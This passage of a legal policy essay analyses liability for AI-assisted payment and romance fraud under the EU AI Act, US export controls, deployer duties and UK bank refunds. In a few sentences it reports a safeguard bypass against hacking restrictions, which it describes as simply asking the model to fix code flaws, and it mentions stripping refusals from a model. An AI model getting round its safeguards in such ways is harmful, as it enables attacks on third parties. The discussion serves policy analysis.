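The Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system, such as an app built on a model. The *provider* of either is, broadly, the company that puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The words therefore shift by one place from the ones used so far:

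| Party in the invented case | Term used so far | Role under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Company that sells the app | Deployer | Provider of an AI system |
| Customer who sends the false reminders | User | Probably a deployer |
| Email service that carries them | None | None |

The user probably counts as a deployer because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. These guidelines aren't binding, but regulators will normally follow them.

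A company that builds an app on someone else's model is normally the provider of the app (the AI system) but not of the model. A company that builds an app on its own model is usually the provider of both, because putting a model into one's own product generally counts as placing the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

Many deployers also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this makes them model providers only in exceptional cases. Under separate Commission guidelines from 2025, the rough test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand business letters would use well under a millionth of that power. A deployer can therefore make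 a model noticeably better at writing invoices without taking on a model provider's duties.

### Duties of every model provider

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different applications. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Almost any model behind a commercial writing app would qualify.

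The European Commission's official text of *Article 53*, as amended in July 2026, lists four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

None of these four duties is about fraud. The closest is the documentation duty, because the documentation must include the provider's acceptable-use policy, but Article 53 doesn't require that policy to forbid anything in particular. A provider could comply with all four even if its model wrote fake invoices for anyone who asked.

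The documentation might still matter in a lawsuit. If the developer had told the deployer that the model readily writes messages in the names of real companies, the deployer could hardly claim later that such use was unforeseeable.

### Extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Article 51, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes, presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

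6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is about two-thirds of the threshold, so the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk, even though it could write a convincing fake payment reminder. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would be well over the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as how many people use them, and a provider above it can try to show that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

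According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of these models must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate risks. Article 55 also requires them to protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

The reporting duty probably wouldn't cover the invented case. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", and a lawyer could argue that $120,000 lost to deceit qualifies. But the rest of the definition concerns deaths, disrupted infrastructure, environmental damage and violations of fundamental rights, so a regulator would be unlikely to agree.

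The duty to mitigate is more promising for fraud victims, because systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", and mass fraud could plausibly cause that. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Fake payment reminders don't require such capabilities, and small models were good enough for the university phishing experiment.

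A system that researched 100,000 people and then kept up a convincing romance with each for two months would be a better candidate for a systemic risk. Even that ability may not stay specific to the best models for long, since cheaper models tend to catch up within a year or two. This makes the legal test rather odd, because a method of fraud becomes more dangerous as it becomes available to everyone, but less clearly a systemic risk.

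### Does mass fraud count as harmful manipulation?

The main guide to these duties is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. A provider that signs and follows it has an easier time showing that it complies with the Act. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that signatories must always assess:

1. attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
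2. humans losing control of a model
3. large-scale cyber-attacks
4. harmful manipulation

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the four risks as largely traditional AI safety concerns. Only the last could cover ordinary fraud. The code defines it as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

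The false reminders involve deception, but 3,000 businesses aren't a large population, and a clerk who approves a $20,000 payment probably isn't the kind of decision-maker the drafters had in mind. The drafters mention possible damage to democracy and fundamental rights, but not lost money. Romance scams fit the definition better. The definition gives particular weight to long exchanges in which people don't realize that someone is influencing them, and a large enough operation could reach a large population.

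Signatories to the Code of Practice are still working out what counts as harmful manipulation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that their taskforce has discussed which scenarios to test, such as those involving chatbots and widely distributed AI content.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories also have to look beyond the four risks. Under the code, they must draw on a longer list of examples that includes threats to "economic security" and risks from illegal or false content. A signatory would have trouble defending a failure to consider fraud.

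A developer could consider fraud and still reasonably decide to do very little. Signatories to the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's supervision. A developer could argue that free models already write good false invoices, so its own model adds almost no danger. This substitution argument also appears in the dispute over causation, but it is more convincing here because the Act concerns risks specific to advanced models, not who helped with a particular fraud. Realistically, the code will at most lead developers to test how well their strongest models can run a scam and to act if the results are alarming.

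### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 is the part of the Act that fits fraud most naturally, though it is outside the chapter on general-purpose models. It prohibits certain practices outright, including selling or using an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission gave scams aimed at older people as an example of this second practice.

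The user in the invented case may well have broken the first ban, but that adds little to a charge of fraud. The ban is harder to apply to the deployer, whose app drafts ordinary letters and isn't designed to deceive. The seller in variant D is much more exposed, since it designed and advertised its tool for deception. Fines for breaking Article 5 go up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

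In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new prohibited practices among the changes, but these involve sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, not fraud.

### Marking AI-generated text

Article 50 is meant to help people recognize AI-generated content, and the Commission lists fraud among the risks the article is meant to reduce. Three of its rules might matter to the six firms.

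The first requires providers of systems that talk directly to people to design them so that people know they're dealing with AI. It doesn't cover the reminders, because the Commission excludes text that a person passes on to someone else. It would cover an AI agent that courted a victim by itself, and such an agent would be nearly useless for a romance scam if it kept saying it was an AI. But the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to draft replies and then sent the replies themselves, so the rule doesn't cover those either.

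Another rule, in Article 50, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognize it, and to make a detection tool available. For text, the mark is usually a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice. The Commission says Article 50 covers systems, not the models underneath them.

The duty has large gaps. It doesn't apply to correcting grammar, light polishing or translation, which are among the main things scam workers wanted from ChatGPT. A separate code of practice on marking also exempts very short text. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* reports that the code requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and accepts that watermarks in text may be less reliable. Many polite payment reminders are shorter than that.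 A fraudster can also paraphrase a marked letter with another tool, or use one that doesn't mark text in the first place.

Even a perfect mark wouldn't help much. If all of the app's 1,000,000 reminders carry the mark and 100 are fraudulent, a clerk who detects it learns only that the chance of fraud is 1 in 10,000. The clerk needs to know whose bank account the reminder gives. The mark can't lead investigators to the fraudster either, because the Commission advises providers, for privacy reasons, not to process information about the content's creator when marking it.

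The third rule requires deployers, in this case the user, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. But the Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video, and the text rule covers only published text. The Commission specifically excludes private correspondence, even for business. So the user has no duty to disclose that AI wrote the reminders, and a fraudster would have ignored such a duty anyway.

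### Timetable and enforcement

Most of the provisions that matter here now apply:

| Date | What took or takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Duty to mark output from systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
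| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

The omnibus set the December date by giving existing systems four extra months. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. That delay doesn't normally affect a general writing app, because the Act uses "high-risk" for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring.

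The Commission's AI Office supervises model providers. It also supervises apps whose provider built the underlying model, a role that the omnibus expanded. National authorities supervise most other apps, including the one in the invented case, because its model came from another company. A complaint about the reminders could therefore go to two regulators, one for the developer and one for the deployer.

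Model providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the fine only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum for breaching Article 50 is the same, except that small and medium-sized companies face whichever figure is lower. A deployer with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000, none of which would go to the victims.

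### What a fraud victim can do

Each of the six firms, like anyone else with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act, can complain to a national authority, which might investigate and fine the deployer. The Act also gives companies that build on a model a specific right to complain about its provider, but it does not give that right to people defrauded by someone using the model.

The AI Act creates no general right to damages. Consumer organizations can bring collective actions over breaches that harm consumers, which might help victims of a romance scam but not defrauded businesses. Even in those actions, national law largely determines whether anyone gets compensation.

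In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for such claims, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal probably made little difference to fraud victims. The presumption would have connected the fault to the output, but in the invented case everyone knows where the reminders came from. The firms would have more trouble proving that the supplier was at fault and that, without that fault, they would have kept their money.

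The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software. Manufacturers also cannot reduce their liability merely because someone else's act contributed to the damage, which would weaken the usual argument that the fraudster's crime relieves the provider of liability.

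But the directive doesn't cover money lost to fraud. Article 6 limits damage to death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under the directive's preamble, "pure economic loss" can't trigger liability by itself. Article 5 also gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, which excludes the six firms.

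A romance-scam victim who developed severe depression might have a claim for the illness if they could show that the AI product was defective. They still couldn't recover their savings this way. The directive covers financial losses that result from an injury, such as lost wages, but this victim lost the savings before becoming ill.

### Using a breach of the Act in a national court

A breach of the Act could still help a claim under national law. In Germany, someone who breaks a law intended to protect others must compensate them, even for purely financial loss if the law was meant to prevent it. Article 50 is the best candidate for such a law because fraud is one of the stated reasons for it. Article 53 is a poor candidate because it mainly serves regulators, app makers and copyright owners.

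The EU's highest court has shown that technical rules can protect individuals too. In a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, it held that emissions rules protect car buyers as well as the environment, so countries must let buyers claim compensation for cars fitted with illegal devices. The court was more cautious in *Schmitt* (2017), a case about defective breast implants, where it largely left the question of whether patients could sue the company that had certified the manufacturer's quality system to national law.

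The six firms have a weaker case than the car buyers, because the buyers relied on a certificate that their cars met the rules, while the firms didn't know the app existed. France might be a better place to sue, because its general rule on fault doesn't bar claims for purely financial losses and a breach of a statutory duty can count as fault.

In either country, the firms would still have to prove causation. If the deployer unlawfully failed to mark the reminders, the breach would make no difference where a clerk had never heard of watermarks and would have paid anyway. A breach of Article 55 would help the firms more if, for example, the developer had ignored its own tests showing that its model was exceptionally good at impersonating vendors. The firms would then need to show which safeguard would have stopped this user.

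Suppliers will want to cite the Act in their own defence, as proof that they were careful. Following the code of practice would be decent evidence of reasonable care for the risks it covers in detail, but weak evidence for payment fraud, which it barely addresses.

### Variants A and C under the Act

In variant A, both suppliers could obey every rule and the six firms would still lose $120,000. The developer would have its documentation in order and, if its model were above the threshold, a risk assessment that might mention fraud. The deployer would mark any reminders long enough to need it. Neither would have to check who the customer was or whose bank account appeared in the letters. (The Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to close the account in variant B either, although other EU law may.)

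In variant C, the rules are lighter still. If the model has no systemic risk and the developer released it under a free and open licence, Article 53 exempts the developer from the documentation duties and requires only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A developer that released only a model doesn't have to mark the text as AI-generated, because Article 50 covers systems. A fraudster who built a program around the model might technically become the provider of a system and have to mark its output, including fake invoices.

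If the open-weight model is above the threshold, however, the developer has all the duties of Article 55. A developer that has signed the code must also consider its release strategy and how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. It has to do this before the release because it can't take the model back afterwards. The Act therefore applies to variant C while the developer still has control, but only for the largest models, and a fraudster who wants 3,000 payment reminders can use a smaller one.

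## Borrowing from dual-use export controls

The EU's AI Act requires model providers to give a lot of information about their models but very little about their customers. Export control law has long required sellers to consider who is buying. It covers *dual-use* goods, which have both civil uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. A precise machine tool can make parts for cars or missiles, so governments don't want to ban it or let just anyone buy it. A writing app that drafts honest and false reminders equally well poses a similar problem, though with far less at stake.

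### How an exporter decides whether it needs a licence

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. A company that wants to send something abroad works through five questions:

1. *Is the item listed?* The Commerce Control List describes many items by technical performance, such as how accurately a machine tool cuts.
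2. *Where is it going?* A listed item may need a licence for China but not for Canada.
3. *Who will receive it?* BIS publishes the names of companies and people who can't receive certain goods without a licence.
4. *What will they use it for?* Work on missiles, for example, can make a licence necessary.
5. *Does a catch-all rule apply?* Even an unlisted item may need a licence if the seller knows about a forbidden use.

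The catch-all rules matter most here, because polite letters would not be on a control list. Under section 744.2 of *Title 15* of the federal regulations, a seller needs a licence to send any item covered by the EAR to most countries if it knows the item will go into certain nuclear work. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* confirms that rules of this kind can apply to unlisted goods. So shipping ordinary steel pipe can be illegal purely because of what the seller knows. The law is harsher for listed items, because a company that exports one without a required licence can owe a civil penalty even for an honest mistake.

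Other countries use much the same method. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but the lists aren't binding and each government makes its own licensing decisions. The EU's dual-use regulation has a common list and a catch-all for unlisted items. An exporter who is aware that an unlisted item is meant for, say, chemical weapons must tell the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

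### What counts as knowledge

The EAR's definition of knowledge, which Export Law Blog quotes, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or willfully avoided learning the facts. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, describes this awareness as an equal alternative to actual knowledge, though criminal liability also requires willfulness.

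This standard is easier to meet than intent, because an exporter can know about a missile programme and hate it. It is harder to meet than negligence, because it depends on what the exporter was aware of, not on what a more careful company would have realised. BIS once considered moving much closer to negligence. In BIS's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), the agency proposed a "reasonable person" standard, with "more likely than not" replacing "high probability". The older wording is still in force. (Confusingly, the EAR treat "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, so the phrase is probably narrower in export law than in the FTC's proposed impersonation rule.)

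Under BIS's guidance in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter can normally take a customer's word and has no duty to investigate. If a *red flag* appears, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, the exporter must ask questions. It can go ahead if the answers explain the order. Otherwise, it should stop or put the matter to BIS, because going ahead risks a finding that it acted knowingly.

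Secondary liability has no such middle step, and the earlier invented example shows why one is useful. In that example, 40 accounts wrote in the names of more than 50 businesses, and only one belonged to a fraudster. A 1 in 40 chance is far from a high probability, so the deployer wouldn't "know" of a fraud just because an account was on that list. But it would have to ask. Suppose 38 of the 39 honest customers can show that they work for the businesses they name, and the fraudster can't. Two accounts are left, each with a 1 in 2 chance of being fraudulent. A specific complaint about one of them could show which one is the fraudster's.

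BIS also tells exporters not to "self-blind", for instance by having sales staff discourage customers from saying what a product is for. Failing to set up a way for warnings to reach senior people can also count as self-blinding. That standard would cover a company that never set up an inbox for abuse reports, while ordinary willful blindness might not.

In practice, BIS may go further than its definition suggests. GW Thompson Law describes a case against Unisol, which sold cameras. BIS concluded from another company's warning that Unisol knew its sale was illegal, although the charging letter didn't address whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning. The law firm questions whether a tip-off should be enough by itself. Under BIS's approach, two unread complaints could count as knowledge for the deployer in variant B, which is very close to liability for negligence.

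The guidance also leaves a gap when applied to an app, because it concerns information that "comes to your firm". For lasers, that usually means a salesperson sees the order. The deployer received the 300 vendor names only as data stored on its servers. A legislature borrowing this standard would have to decide whether a pattern in the logs counts as a red flag even if no one has looked at them.

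### Attempts to control AI models

The US government has tried to apply export controls to AI models directly, with little success. In January 2025 BIS added the trained parameters, or *weights*, of some models to the control list. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and required a licence to send their weights to any country. Open-weight models were exempt. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the threshold would rise with the most advanced published model, presumably because there is little point in controlling a model no better than one anyone can download.

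That exemption follows the general principle that the EAR don't apply to most information and software published without restrictions. Export law can therefore control almost nothing in variant C.

The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, before enforcing it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

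On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that researchers had found a way past safeguards meant to stop the models helping with hacking. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) says Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models four days later.

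The legal basis was doubtful. BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export, and Mayer Brown notes that a bill to give BIS power over remote access was still pending. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the government for having published no criteria. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a similar objection.

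The episode also shows what can happen when a control covers a whole model because of one kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the reported bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. The government evidently took the danger more seriously. But if Anthropic's description is right, the harmful request looked like an honest one, just as a fraudster's request for a payment reminder does. Everyone else lost access too, and Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

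### Identity checks for cloud customers

A less drastic approach is to verify customers' identities. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring this of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, for their foreign customers. It noted that similar checks in other industries address risks including fraud. The companies would also have to report foreigners training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Such activity includes social engineering (tricking people, as in phishing), according to the National Law Review.

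The proposed reporting duty was stricter than ordinary export law. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*, a company would violate it by failing to report a transaction it "knows or should know" about, which is roughly a negligence standard. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the duty in January 2025. A newer bill, the Cloud Security Act, is much milder. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

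A legislature could extend the identity check to companies that sell writing tools, though neither the proposal nor the bill is aimed at them. If each check took a customer ten minutes, valued at $30 an hour, checking a million customers would cost $5 million of their time. The checks would have to prevent about 42 frauds of $120,000 each to offset that cost. That might be possible if the app had 100 fraudsters, as in the earlier example, but a fraudster who poses as other people's vendors might well sign up under someone else's identity.

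### Where the comparison breaks down

Control lists work best when the dangerous version of a product is measurably better than the harmless one and few companies can make it. No measurable difference in quality separates fraudulent text from harmless text. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the EU example would have taken about a sixteenth of the January 2025 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the model could still write a convincing payment reminder.

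Export licensing also operates on a much smaller scale than AI use. BIS handles roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, while more than a billion people use AI. The Cato Institute quotes Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argue that export rules suit transfers of fixed information "between known parties" but fit poorly with systems that produce endless new output for possibly anonymous users.

Much fraud never crosses a border either, as when a fraudster in Ohio deceives a firm in Texas. Export law can justify delaying many honest buyers because a single mistake might help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it would be hard to justify as many delays to prevent a $20,000 loss. Finally, Anthropic could turn off its hosted models the day the letter arrived, but no developer can turn off an open-weight model after releasing it.

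A supplier could still use the parts of export law that don't depend on a list: duties that increase with the evidence, checks on suspicious customers, and record-keeping. Exporters generally have to keep records for five years. That would be too long for everybody's letters, which may contain private information. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days and said that even this caused real difficulties with customers. But 30 days is too short for a firm that learns of a false invoice six weeks later, because the record would already be deleted. The deployer could keep the business names and bank details for a year or two and delete the rest of each letter sooner.

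### Controlling bulk use instead of the model

Supporters of the export approach can answer many of these objections by applying the controls to bulk use. The November 2026 rule does something like this for chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' computing power. Below it, this particular requirement doesn't apply to the same chips, though the requirement can start to apply later if the data centre's customers change.

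Similarly, a writing app could let anyone draft ten reminders without asking questions, but start asking them when an account writes in the names of more than 50 businesses. The user in variant B could avoid the questions by opening 60 accounts with five names each. The chip rule deals with a similar trick by adding together data centres that work as one, and the deployer could link accounts that share a payment card or device. A careful fraudster would use different cards and devices, but that takes work.

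A bulk rule would also miss fraud aimed at a single target, such as the home buyer in Missouri.

### A red-flag checklist for variant B

Most of the flags below come from BIS's guidance. The outside warning comes from Unisol's case.

| Export red flag | Equivalent for the writing app | Present in variant B? | Possible honest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product doesn't fit the buyer's business | The customer writes in the names of many unrelated businesses | Yes, 300 of them | The customer is a bookkeeper |
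| The shipping route is abnormal | Letters direct payments to new bank accounts | Yes, in every reminder | A finance company has bought the invoices |
| An outsider warns the seller | A vendor complains about a false letter | Yes, two complaints | A competitor is lying |
| The buyer has little business background | The customer has no website or company registration | Unknown | The business is new |
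| The buyer is evasive about the product's use | The customer can't show that the vendors agreed to the letters | Unknown until the deployer asks | Clients are slow to reply |

Any one of these could be innocent, but together the three that are present should make the deployer pause the account's reminders and ask for an explanation. The deployer could pick five of the 300 vendors, look up their phone numbers itself, and call to ask whether they had hired this customer. If they hadn't, it should close the account. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS to decide, but no agency does that for payment reminders, so the deployer would have to decide alone.

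The cost to honest bulk senders would probably be modest if the deployer checks only a sample. Suppose each of the 39 honest customers spends two hours answering questions, at $30 an hour, and sends $200,000 of invoices a day late. At 8 percent annual interest, the delay costs about $44, so each customer loses about $104 and all 39 lose about $4,100. The deployer's reviews cost $600, and five ten-minute calls for each of the 40 accounts cost another $1,000. The total is about $5,700, while an early review would save roughly $100,000 in variant B.

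Requiring proof from every client would be much more expensive. A bookkeeper with 200 clients might need ten minutes for each, or 33 hours in total, at a cost of $1,000. Many bookkeepers would switch to an app that didn't ask, and the fraudster could switch too. Even the cheaper check would be annoying if the same customers had to repeat it every month. BIS pre-approves some trusted foreign buyers so that they don't need a new licence for each shipment. The deployer could similarly let bookkeepers who have passed the check skip repeating it, as long as it reviewed them again when a complaint arrived or an account's activity changed sharply.

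## Placing duties on deployers, platforms and banks

The deployer would have to run these checks on bulk senders. Supporters of deployer liability argue that few deployers will bother unless fraud costs them money.

### The case for deployer liability

The deployer chooses to use a general-purpose model for payment reminders, designs the form customers fill in (perhaps with a box for new bank details), and writes the advertisements. It has the account's history of requests and the customer's card details.

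The deployer also knows better than the developer what counts as unusual use of its app. Three hundred vendor names on one account would be ordinary in an app for bookkeepers but unusual in an app for wedding speeches. A developer that serves thousands of apps would have to learn what is normal in each of them.

A deployer can also restrict new customers until it knows them better. The fraudster's reminders cause an average loss of $40 each, so a limit of 50 reminders in an account's first month would cut that month's expected loss to $2,000 per account, though the fraudster could open more accounts.

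Critics object that many deployers are tiny. A two-person company with $200,000 a year in revenue couldn't pay a $120,000 award, and if it closed, the victims would get little. A company with almost nothing to lose also has less reason to be careful. Most American states deal with this problem for money transmitters by making them post a bond, which pays customers if the company can't. A bond would be hard to justify for an app with 200 customers, but even the smallest deployer can read its complaints and count the business names on each account.

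Another objection is that deployers know little about the models they rent. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found that all six consumer AI services it examined reserved the right to change the service without notice. If deployers rent models on similar terms, an app could start inventing reasons for new bank details after an update that the deployer never chose. That is a good reason to hold the developer responsible for faults in the model, but it doesn't excuse the deployer in variant B, because the warnings were in its own account records and complaints.

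The privacy objection is harder to answer. To spot patterns of fraud, the deployer has to keep records of who owes money to whom. Anyone who stole those records would have a list of real vendors and their customers, which is what an invoice fraudster needs.

The deployer can reduce this risk by using a secret key to turn each vendor name into a code. The same name always produces the same code, so software can still count the different names on an account. When a vendor complains, the deployer generates that vendor's code and searches for it. But "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" produce different codes unless the software standardises names first. The deployer also can't use the codes to show a court what a letter contained.

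### What contracts can and can't shift

The user agrees to the deployer's terms, and the deployer agrees to the developer's. Each contract usually shifts the risk of misuse to the customer, often through an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses.

Pandit and colleagues read the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. None of the six services accepted any liability for its outputs. The terms made users solely responsible for what they typed and what the model produced, and liable for both if a third party complained.

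The researchers object that users can't see or control how the model turns a request into text, and that companies add hidden instructions. They argue that terms like these may be unfair under EU consumer law, where the test is bad faith and a significant imbalance against the consumer. This is a good argument for an honest customer whose app makes up a false statement, but it doesn't apply to a fraudster who typed the false account number.

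The study covered consumer terms but not the contracts under which businesses rent models, which are sometimes more generous. For example, several developers promise to cover business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but such promises don't normally extend to fraud by those businesses' own customers.

None of these terms binds the six firms, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Clauses that make the user solely responsible, cap damages or require arbitration don't stop a stranger from suing the deployer. One of the six firms could be an exception if it used the same app for its own letters, because the deployer would then argue that the firm had accepted the terms. A court might well decide that the terms covered only the firm's own use of the app, but the firm would have to spend money on the argument.

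Contracts affect which company pays. If the deployer compensates the six firms, its indemnity from the fraudster is worth almost nothing. An indemnity that the deployer gave the developer is worth much more, at least if the deployer is solvent. So a law that makes developers liable could leave deployers paying instead, unless it also restricts indemnities. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, but courts would have to decide whether that covers indemnities.

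A deployer's terms can also hurt its own case. Banning impersonation shows that the deployer foresaw it, which will look bad if the deployer then ignores two complaints about it.

### Deployers under the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would treat a deployer like a developer if the deployer caused harm by substantially modifying an AI system or by intentionally using it contrary to its intended use. A seller in variant D that removed the refusals from someone else's model would probably have done both.

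The bill is much harder to apply to the deployer in variant B, which only failed to act while its customer misused the app. Writing instructions for the model or fine-tuning it on business letters might count as a modification, but the six firms would have to show that the change was substantial and that it caused their loss. The reminders would probably have been good enough without the change. The firms might do better to argue that the company that designed the app is its developer, even if another company trained the underlying model. They would still face the bill's other problems, including its unclear wording on whether companies can sue.

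### A deployer's procedure for variant B

The deployer needs a procedure that starts with the first warning and ends with telling other people. Each step can fail.

| Step | What the deployer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | Publishes an address for complaints; has software list accounts that use many business names | Nobody reads the complaints; the user spreads the names over several accounts |
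| Save the records | Copies the account details, vendor names, bank details and login times | Routine deletion has already removed them |
| Pause the account | Stops new reminders and tells the customer why | The user has kept a good reminder and changes the names by hand |
| Check the explanation | Calls some of the vendors on numbers it has looked up itself | Nobody answers, or the user also does honest work for the vendors it calls |
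| Decide | A named employee closes or restores the account within two working days and records the reasons | The employee doesn't want to lose a customer; the user comes back with a new card |
| Warn others | Tells the receiving banks, the vendors and the developer | The bank ignores a stranger's report; the developer can't identify the user elsewhere |

The deployer should save the records before pausing the account, because the user will learn from the pause that someone has noticed. In many apps the user could then delete the account and everything in it.

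If the deployer pauses the account after 1,500 of the 3,000 reminders, it prevents about $60,000 of expected losses. But the first 1,500 have already been sent, and on average three of the firms that received them will still pay a total of $60,000. The deployer has the fraudster's bank details in its records. If it quickly alerts the receiving bank, the bank may be able to freeze the money, which could easily be worth as much as the suspension. The vendors can also help by warning their customers.

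The notice to the developer should include the dates, the pattern of requests, the fraudster's bank details and any code the deployer attached to this customer's requests. If the developer still has requests from other apps and its contracts allow it, it could search them for the same bank details. But the deployer has a reason to stay quiet. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services could suspend or terminate customers for breaking the terms, but none explained which breaches led to which penalty. A deployer renting a model on equally vague terms might fear that reporting its own customer would get its whole app cut off. Developers could fix this by promising not to punish deployers that report promptly.

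Honest customers also need some protection. Only four of the six services offered to involve a person in decisions to suspend or terminate an account. A bookkeeper whose clients' reminders stop because an account is suspended needs to be able to reach a person that day.

### Refunds from British banks

Even a deployer with perfect safeguards can't stop someone who writes fraudulent messages with an open-weight model. Another approach is to make the companies that transfer the money or carry the message compensate the victim. The victim then doesn't have to find out who wrote the message or whether an AI wrote it. Banks are also easy to find and usually able to pay.

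The UK has gone furthest. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to refund most losses from *authorised push payment* fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. In this kind of fraud, the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money themselves, for example with a false invoice. The victim's bank pays the refund and then collects half from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund, except for vulnerable customers, and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent. The rule covers individuals, small charities and *micro-enterprises*, which have fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. It doesn't cover payments abroad.

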